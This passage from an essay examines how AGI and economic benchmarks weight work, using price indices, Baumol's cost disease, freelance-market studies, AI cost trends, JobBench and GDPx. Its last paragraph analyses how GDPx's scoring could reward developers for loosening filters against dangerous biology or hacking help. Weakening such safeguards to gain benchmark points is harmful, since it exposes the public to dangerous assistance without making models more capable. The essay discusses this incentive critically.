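Here c is the price of each kind of work and q is the amount people buy, with 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later one. In the example where people buy three times as much office work, the old basket cost $6 million and now costs $2.76 million, so the Laspeyres index is 0.46, a fall of 54%. The new basket would have cost $13.2 million at the old prices and now costs $3.48 million, so the Paasche index is 0.26, a fall of 74%. The Fisher index is 0.35, a fall of 65%.

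The Laspeyres index understates the benefit of lower prices because it doesn't account for people buying more of whatever gets cheaper, while the Paasche index overstates it. Fisher's average of the two is a sensible compromise for measuring inflation, because the change in the cost of maintaining the same standard of living usually lies between them.

The geometric mean is less convincing for a score. The geometric mean of 60% and 31% is 43%, and the same average gives care, driving and cleaning 53%, so the shares add up to only 96%. Rescaling them to 100% gives the system a score of 45%. It's hard to say what this is 45% of, since it doesn't describe either year's economy.

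Chained weights change every year, and the results for successive years are linked into a series. One way to chain a score is to count only each year's gains in ability, at that year's weights:

$$C_T = C_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i w_{i,t}\,(p_{i,t} - p_{i,t-1})$$

C is the chained score, w is the weight of task i in year t, and p is the system's success rate. In a year when only prices change, every term in brackets is zero, so the score stays at 60%. Chaining therefore keeps price changes from looking like a loss of ability. It also lets new jobs enter the list and old ones fade out, so the system of 1930 would have received little credit for harvesting that was judged by hand-sickle standards.

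But suppose the office system then learns to care, drive and clean. After the fall in office prices, that work accounts for 87% of spending, so the chained score rises from 60% to 147%. If the system had learned the same skills in the opposite order, with the same 90% fall in price after the first step, it would have scored 40% plus 94%, or 134%. In both cases it can do all the work there is, and no system can do 147% of it. (US statisticians chain real GDP, and its parts don't add up to the total either, though the discrepancy is usually much smaller.)

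A chained score is useful for tracking how much each year's progress mattered at the time, but it can't show that a system does most of the work, because it is no longer a share of any total.

### Why pay moves towards what machines can't do

The 90% fall was an assumption, but economists have good reasons to expect spending to move away from automated work. In the 1960s William Baumol studied why live performances kept getting more expensive. Suppose a factory worker makes ten radios a day, and a string quartet needs a day to rehearse and give one concert. If musicians and factory workers earn the same, the concert costs as much in wages as 40 radios. Better machinery then lets the factory worker make 100 a day. The musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or they would leave for the factory, so a concert now costs as much as 400 radios.

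The quartet's price rose because other work became more productive, not because it plays better than before. Haircuts are expensive in rich countries for the same reason. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying radios and concerts in the same proportions, a growing share of their spending goes to concerts. Current weights then shift towards work that machines have not yet improved.

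The best economic case for weighting by cost comes from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements in a competitive economy, it implies that

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \sum_i s_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

Y is total output, s is task i's share of all costs, and A is the productivity of that task. If office work accounts for 60% of costs and becomes 1% more productive, output rises by about 0.6%. (Hulten's theorem covers industries, which also sell to one another, so it uses an industry's sales divided by GDP.) Cost shares are therefore the right weights for estimating how much a slightly better machine would add to output.

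A machine that outperforms people at most work is a large improvement. The next table compares a projection that keeps the original cost shares with the outcome if every product needed office work and other work in fixed proportions. It assumes that displaced office workers can move to the other jobs and that their work is worth as much there.

| Productivity of office work | Output projected from original cost shares | Output with fixed proportions |
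|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.006 times | 1.006 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 2.5 times |

The two columns agree for the 1% improvement but differ for larger ones. With fixed proportions, care, driving and cleaning become a bottleneck, so output can never exceed 2.5 times its original level, the same limit as in the earlier example of partial automation.

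Once office work is ten times as productive, it makes up 13% of costs, the same share as in the repricing example. A further 1% improvement in it adds 0.13% to output, while a 1% improvement in the other work adds 0.87%. The old weights give the correct value of the first small improvement and the current weights give the correct value of the next one, but neither set gives the value of the whole tenfold increase.

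Fixed proportions are an extreme case. If buyers can replace a home visit with an online consultation, or a delivery with a download, the bottleneck matters less and the share of office work falls less or even rises. But it is hard to see how an online service could replace lifting a patient out of bed.

### Work that did not exist in the base year

Automation also leaves room for new jobs that existing lists don't include. David Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that had appeared since 1940, such as wind turbine technician. A test with 1940 weights would leave out most of the work those people do.

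If new work had appeared at a steady rate, a list would lose about 11% of its coverage in ten years. That loss is tolerable for a forecast about the 2030s but not for a standard meant to last a century. The estimate is rough because a new job title doesn't always mean new tasks. People served wine long before the census listed sommeliers. AI could also speed up the creation of new jobs, or eventually do them as soon as they appear.

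Some new work consists of old tasks in new combinations. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort Upwork job postings into more than 400 standard tasks. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related postings in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025, as clients asked for more video production, marketing automation and links between AI and other software. AI-related postings also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. A fixed list of tasks can include every part of such a project but omit the work of combining them.

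### Price, quantity and mix

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for repricing because every job is a new contract. But total spending on a kind of work can change with the price of the same job, the number of jobs, or the mix of jobs clients want. An average price does not separate these causes, as a hypothetical translation market shows.

| | Small jobs | Large jobs | Average price | Total spending |
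|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 at $100 | 20 at $1,000 | $280 | $28,000 |
| After AI | 20 at $80 | 20 at $900 | $490 | $19,600 |

Every translator who does the same job as before earns less for it. But the average price rises by 75% because most of the small jobs have disappeared. Translation's current weight would have fallen, but someone who looked only at the average price would conclude that translation had become more valuable.

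Siddiq and Zhang (2026) provide evidence on quantity and mix in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, the study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts mentioned earlier. They followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared fields by how exposed their tasks are to language models. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in the most exposed fields, such as translation, fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed fields. In the last year of the study, the gap was 9.6%.

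Clients in exposed fields also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with above-average rates got more contracts than the rest. In the most exposed fields, that advantage shrank by an extra 3.2%, which is not statistically significant, but by a statistically significant 7.9% in the final year. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may now see freelancers as more interchangeable, because AI helps weaker ones most.

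Clients changed whom they hired, but this does not mean that prices fell. If a client hires someone at $30 an hour instead of someone at $50, spending falls by 40% for the same hours without any freelancer charging less. The study can't show whether anyone lowered their rate, because the hourly rates all come from one snapshot in March 2026. Clients also agreed a fixed price for 61% of the contracts, and that price may have little to do with the posted rate. The study leaves out people who closed their accounts before the snapshot, so it may understate the damage.

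An earlier study by Xiang Hui and colleagues measured earnings as well as contracts. Its early results, described in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, showed that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. Earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%, which either lower prices or smaller jobs could explain.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI. The interviews suggest that when clients use the same tools, they base the price on the shorter working time. Suppose a logo used to take ten hours at $20 an hour and now takes two. A client who knows this offers $40 instead of $200. The price has fallen by 80%, but the designer still earns $20 an hour, so official wage statistics would show no change.

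### The OpenAI–Upwork study

Chin and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related postings than in other postings in the same field and month. This looks more encouraging for freelancers, but the figure compares two kinds of project rather than the price of one kind before and after AI. Clients with bigger projects may be more likely to mention AI.

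The hourly postings help separate price from quantity. AI-related ones offered rates only 1.5% higher but required 41% more hours, so the job as a whole was worth about 43% more, almost entirely because there was more work to do. By contrast, Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than others. Differences between fields probably account for much of the gap between 34% and 1.5%, although the first figure measures earnings and the second measures posted rates.

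Chin and colleagues also compared ChatGPT use with job postings on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations, but only 1.3% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026. Over two years, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for much less, came to make up a larger share of postings.

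Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted the pattern one would expect if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers. They either were common in ChatGPT relative to Upwork and lost share of Upwork postings, or were less common in ChatGPT and gained share. The method probably understates this pattern because both measures divide by a kind of work's Upwork share in early 2023. Work that happened to have few postings then would seem both common in ChatGPT relative to Upwork and fast-growing, which is the opposite of the pattern. But the other 20 kinds of work did not fit, so direct replacement can explain only part of the change.

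A category's share of postings can differ from its share of spending, because a $50 job counts as much as a $5,000 one. The share can also rise while the number of postings falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the number of Upwork projects fell by 19.1% overall in the first half of 2026. Video and animation went from 8.6% of postings to just under 10% over the previous year. If the 19.1% drop is also measured against a year earlier, video and animation postings fell by about 6% even though their share grew.

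Employees of OpenAI and Upwork wrote the study. OpenAI sells AI tools and Upwork charges fees on freelancers' contracts, so both companies gain if people believe that AI makes freelance work more valuable. The study does report the fall in content writing, which OpenAI describes in the subtitle of its announcement as "shifting demand for freelance services".

Huxiu's other figures show why a current weight must account for both price and quantity. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative work than a year before, but freelancers earned 13% less per contract on average, which implies that total spending rose about 65%. AI hurt contracts of $500 or less the most. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 large categories, including drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

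### Employees' pay

*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the evidence, warns that freelance platforms cover a small part of the labour market and largely exclude teamwork. The weights in a wage-weighted score come from employees' pay, and studies of that pay have reached conflicting conclusions about what is changing.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is based on payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Employers mainly adjusted headcount rather than pay.

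Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo. It covers 321 occupations and measures exposure by how people use Anthropic's Claude. Real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect in the other study appeared among the youngest workers, so a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss it.

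Either kind of change reduces an occupation's wage bill and therefore its current weight. For now the effect is small. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year, about a quarter of 1% of the national wage bill, though they consider this conservative.

More recent evidence on AI agents also concerns quantity. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied 34.8 million job postings by listed US companies and measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with the use of AI agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The decline was concentrated in junior jobs. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, but mentions of AI in the companies' filings and earnings calls support the measure.

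*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studies companies that move spending from freelance marketplaces to AI providers. When a company does this, the money leaves the wage bill. A current weight for an affected task would have to include what buyers pay AI providers to do it, and no statistical agency publishes that by task.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The price of automated work depends partly on what the machine costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

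The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year, for a fixed level of performance.

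Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index, and the result depends heavily on the method. In a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each AI model from month to month, prices per unit of text fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The decline was small because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A hedonic index, which uses a statistical model to estimate what the same quality would have cost at different times, fell by about 40% a year.

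Zhu's 40% figure comes from an index of list prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but the data include too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman and Bye's result.

The choice of benchmarks can change how much better one model appears than another without changing which ranks higher, a weakness that affects Zhu's estimate and any other score built from benchmarks. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but, under one method, cut the estimated annual decline by more than half.

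When the cost of AI falls 13-fold, the price of office work should fall by less, because somebody still has to check the result. On GDPval's figures, an average task costs $361 for an expert to do and $86 to review. If the model were free and every result were acceptable, competition could cut the price by at most about 76%.

### Three ways to respond

One response is to fix a base year, as the fully specified definition does with 2025. Different researchers can then check the same claim years apart, even as the list of jobs goes out of date.

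Another option is to let the target move with current prices. This keeps the list up to date and measures how much of today's spending goes to work that machines can do. As a threshold, though, it can fail even with current data. Suppose the office system masters the analysts' work first and scores 30%, and the price of that work then falls by 90%. When the system later masters the professionals' work too, its score is $1.98 million out of $4.38 million, or 45%. It never reaches a majority, so counting a system as AGI from the first day it passes wouldn't help. A system that learned both jobs at once would have scored 60% on its first day.

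The third response is to ask what people would pay if the machine were withdrawn. In the simple repricing example, they would have to hire the office workers back at their old pay, so the machine's work is worth $3.6 million and its share is 60%. If people now buy three times as much office work, the extra work is worth less to them than the old price, because they didn't buy it then, and at least the new price, because they buy it now. If its value falls evenly from the old price to the new one, the extra work is worth about $4 million and the machine's share is 76%.

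| Response | Before prices fall | After a 90% fall | After buyers also triple the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the base year | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Use current weights | 60% | 13% | 31% |
| Value the work as if the machine were withdrawn | 60% | 60% | 76% |

Of the three, withdrawal comes closest to measuring what the machine contributes, but it needs the most guesswork. Customers would lose little if one company's system disappeared, because they could switch to a rival. Losing all such systems overnight would do far more harm than losing them with ten years to retrain. Researchers can ask people about such losses directly in surveys. In 2019 Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, though they are free to use. People would find it much harder to say what they would pay to keep automated accounting,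 which most of them never see.

The farming example also counts against the withdrawal measure. Without tractors and combine harvesters, a large part of the population would have to return to farm work, so by this measure farm machinery still does an enormous share of the world's valuable work. Current weights avoid that conclusion only because success at any job counts for less once the job is cheap.

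A frozen base year is the best of the three options for a definition with a threshold, provided that the claim includes the year, as in "the system outperforms people at most work by 2025 weights." Researchers could add a new base year every decade and score the same systems using both the old and new weights, as statisticians do when they update a price index. To exclude the combine harvester, the definition also needs a condition that doesn't depend on prices, such as the ability to learn a new job.

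## Other ways of weighting work

Fixing a base year stops automation from changing the weights, but wages in that year still reflect licences, bargaining power and scarcity. Anyone who objects to using wages can weight work by something else, such as how many people do it or how much they want it automated, but this changes what the score means.

### Jobs and hours

Weighting occupations by their number of workers measures how many people have jobs that a system could do. In the May 2025 figures, fast food and counter workers hold 2.5% of US jobs and registered nurses hold 2.2%, but under wage weights nursing counts for more than twice as much as fast food and counter work. Headcounts also give more weight than wages do to low-paid, labour-intensive fields such as personal care. Wang and colleagues found that benchmark designers neglect these fields.

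Weighting by headcount gives someone who works ten hours a week the same weight as someone who works fifty. Headcounts also depend on licensing laws, which change how many people work in an occupation. They shrink as machines replace workers, so they need a base year, as wages do.

Weighting work by hours solves the part-time problem and allows unpaid work to be included. For the everyday part of their robot simulations, Aggarwal and Welleck used the American Time Use Survey, which estimates how long people spend on each of 465 activities. They measured paid work in dollars and everyday activities in hours, and kept the two separate because adding them would require "an arbitrary exchange rate".

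The dollar value assigned to unpaid work can determine whether a system passes. Suppose households in the invented economy of 100 workers also do 100,000 hours of unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare a year. At $10 an hour, this work adds $1 million to the $6 million of wages, and the office system's share falls from 60% to 51%. At $20 an hour, the share falls to 45%, so the system no longer does most of the work.

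Measuring all work in hours replaces one exchange rate with another, since every hour then counts the same. If each of the 100 workers works 2,000 hours a year, office work takes up 60,000 of the 300,000 paid and unpaid hours, or 20%. This measure also gives more weight to work done by slower methods, so washing up would count for more in a country with few dishwashing machines.

### Equal weights for each field

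An evaluator who mainly cares about breadth can divide work into fields and weight them equally. This requires no data on pay or employment, but the score depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries, as it does with a count of tasks. If the invented economy's analysts and professionals count as one field, the office system's score falls from 50% to 33%.

Aggarwal and Welleck faced a similar problem when they split tasks into physical actions. They divided each task's original weight among its actions, so splitting a task more finely doesn't increase its total weight. This works only if the task already has a weight from another source, and equal weighting was meant to remove the need for one.

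They also used a stricter method than averaging to encourage breadth. In some rounds of selection, they chose the simulations that most improved coverage of the least-covered field. Only 20 of their 120 simulations come from the round that maximised economic value alone. Another 20 come from a round for everyday life, which aimed to improve coverage of the least-covered of 14 kinds of activity.

### What people already use AI for

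The weights could also come from records of how people use AI. Much of this data already exists, since Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the use of its Claude models across hundreds of occupations. With these weights, a company could measure how well a new model serves its current customers.

Weighting tasks by how much people use AI for them would be a poor measure of general ability, because people mostly use AI for things it can do. The office system in the invented economy is used only for office work, so it would score 100% even though it can't bathe a patient.

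Frequency of use doesn't measure a task's importance either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the company estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6% of their working time. Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

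Patterns of use also change quickly. According to OpenAI research that Newsroom America republished, the average business user's weekly requests to frontier models grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, and technical departments led the growth. Weights based on April usage would probably have been out of date by November.

### What workers want to hand over

Surveys can cover work that people would like AI to do but don't yet use it for. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them completely.

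Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks and at least 4 for 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, 17.1% of tasks got a positive rating, according to the Stanford SALT Lab, which hosts the project. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of Claude use in a sample from the winter of 2024–25, so weights based on use would have been very small for those occupations.

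*JobBench*, released in May 2026, uses these ratings to choose the work in a test of AI agents. It kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and selected 35. Within those occupations, it used only duties that also rated above 3 and could be turned into a digital task with a checkable result. As in GDPval, the preferred measure of importance helps determine which work is included, but the final score is a plain average over tasks.

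The benchmark has 130 tasks, half in a main set and half in an easier one. Reporters, for example, said they wanted help checking facts against source material. In one task, an agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at greatest risk and prepare material for a story. The corresponding GDPval task supplies the sources and requires an edited article.

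An AI judge checks each answer against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An answer gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so an agent gets no credit for reaching the right figure by the wrong method.

Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 45.9% on the main set, the highest of the 36 combinations of model and agent software that *JobBench* reports. GPT-5.5 was next with 42.7%, and no model from outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. Scores on the easier tasks were 26 to 31 points higher. Newer models would probably do better on both.

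GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of its comparisons on GDPval but earned only 38.9% of the rubric points on *JobBench*'s main set. This gap doesn't prove that AI is worse at the work people want to delegate, because the two benchmarks are scored differently and the *JobBench* tasks require more searching through files that sometimes conflict.

Workers' wishes are a good guide to which tools they would welcome, but as weights for a definition of AGI they have two serious problems. They leave out what customers and employers want, and they can change even when the work stays the same. In Shao and colleagues' survey, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work, and the most common concern among them was that AI isn't reliable enough. If AI became more reliable, some of them might want to delegate more, and the weights would shift towards the tasks it had learned to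 do.

### Where AI revenue might come from

The analyst firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026 as an alternative to benchmarks that follow the existing economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will be concentrated in sectors where the most capable models bring a high return. On that view, it is a mistake to select work by its share of GDP or from O*NET's list of occupations, because most of that work will contribute little to AI revenue. In a follow-up later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. If a cheap model does a job well enough, testing the most expensive one on it reveals little about progress.

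GDPx has 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist data companies. They cover 11 domains with equal weights:

- chip design, hardware design and software engineering
- cybersecurity, biology and materials science
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI) and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend)

It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

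The developers aimed for tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead with 19.3%, about twice its predecessor's score, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%.

These results are useful for tracking the best models. A test hardly distinguishes the leading models if they all score 90%, and a chip company choosing a model has no reason to care how well it does concierge work. Kan and colleagues also make a valid point about GDPval, which developers still report for new models even though its designers wrote the tasks before AI agents were common.

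GDPx measures the frontier of AI ability, not the breadth of work that AI can do. Its designers chose fields where they expect AI to be economically valuable, and within them, tasks that models fail. A score of 19.3% therefore does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can do 19.3% of the work in those fields, let alone in the economy. GDPx and APEX-Agents also sample different parts of the same professions. When GDPx launched, almost every model scored exactly zero on its finance and law tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

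With equal weights, the score again depends on how work is divided into categories. Finance and quantitative trading together get 18% of the score, as do chip and hardware design, while software engineering gets 9%. How much GDPx leaves out also depends on whether work is measured by GDP or by wages. Government and real estate make up 33% of the GDP weights for GDPval's nine sectors, but their occupations earn only 6% of the wages in GDPval.

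The revenue claim is a forecast, which Kan and colleagues introduce with "We believe". It could be wrong if cheap models find a billion ordinary uses, or if competition keeps prices low in the fields where AI is most useful. Even accurate revenue figures would measure only what AI companies can charge, which may be far less than what their customers gain. Like present use, future revenue also depends on what AI can do. If robots learned to care for patients, care work might become one of the largest sources of AI revenue, but a benchmark based on today's forecast would have left it out.

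### Comparing systems without agreed weights

People who disagree about weights can still agree on some comparisons. The difference between the scores of two systems, A and B, is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i w_i \,(p_i^A - p_i^B)$$

If system A is at least as good as system B on every task, no task can lower A's weighted total relative to B's, so A scores at least as high under every weighting. If B is better on even one task, B scores higher when that task gets all the weight.

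Few leading models pass that test against their rivals. In the first GDPx results, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each beat the other two in some fields. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; GPT-6 Astra in recursive self-improvement and materials science; and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering.

People can make more comparisons if they at least agree on which weightings are reasonable. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks in which users pick weights from a permitted family, and each choice ranks the models differently. Suppose everyone accepts that the weights should follow jobs, wages or some mix of the two, and a developer revises the office system so that it is slightly worse at office work but can do some driving and cleaning.

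| | Original system | Revised system |
|---|---|---|
| Success at office work | 100% | 95% |
| Success at driving and cleaning | 0% | 20% |
| Success at care work | 0% | 0% |
| Score weighted by jobs | 30% | 34.5% |
| Score weighted by wages | 60% | 61% |

Each system does better than the other on some tasks. But the revised system scores higher whether tasks are weighted by jobs or by wages, so it also scores higher under any mix of the two weightings, and we can rank the systems without choosing a mix.

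When the permitted weights give different results, the result should be reported as a range. The original office system does 30% of the work measured by jobs and 60% measured by wages. The robot that does everything else does 70% by jobs and 40% by wages. In a weighted average of the two measures, the office system scores higher than the robot only if wages get more than two-thirds of the weight. Readers can then see that the disagreement is about how much pay should matter, not about what the machines can do.

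Each field could instead rank the systems, with one system beating another if more fields preferred it. This method needs no explicit weights, but it can fail to produce a winner. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, treating accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model lost to another by two votes to one, so none won. A search over measures of accuracy and efficiency found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

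Averaging each model's rank removes the cycles, but adding a model to the comparison can then reverse the order of two others. In the world history exam, adding Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed. Such reversals were possible in 44 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems when there are at least three options. If a rule always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options without regard to the others, then a single voter determines the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues point out that the theorem allows for any combination of voter preferences, while real measures often follow a pattern. For example, if models are lined up from small and fast to large and accurate, each measure may rank one point on that line highest and rank models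 lower the further they are from it. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. This pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

Voting still involves weights, because giving each field one vote weights all fields equally. The result also doesn't depend on whether a system wins a field by one point or by fifty.

### How weights steer developers

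Developers try to improve the scores that customers and investors look at, so the choice of weights can affect what they build. Suppose a developer of AI for the invented economy can fund only one project, which will raise its system's success rate by ten percentage points in one group's work. With wage weights, the project adds three points to the score if it targets the analysts' or professionals' work and two if it targets care work. With headcount weights, it adds four points for care work, two for the analysts' work and one for the professionals' work.

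Even under headcount weights, the developer gains more per dollar from progress on the analysts' work if progress on care work costs more than twice as much. Changing the weights may therefore do little to steer developers toward work that is expensive to automate or test.

Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development because benchmarks shape which tasks developers train agents on. But programming tasks are easy to check, which could explain both why benchmarks contain so many of them and why developers train on them, so it is hard to tell how much benchmarks influence development. Programming skill is also useful in many other fields, so the focus on it is less narrow than it looks.

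Some evidence suggests that developers' priorities differ from workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues matched startups from the accelerator Y Combinator with the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers were less keen to hand over. *JobBench* is meant to change this by shifting developers from replacing workers to helping them. But weighting tasks by workers' wishes does not guarantee that result. The benchmark includes data entry keyers, who might lose their jobs to a system that took over all the typing they would like to avoid.

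GDPx could encourage developers to weaken their safety measures. Some models have filters that block requests for dangerous help with biology or hacking, and GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. A developer that cared only about the main ranking could raise its score by loosening these filters, without making its model more capable. Kan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology at launch because its filters were weaker. They also publish a ranking that excludes biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and say one can argue for either version.
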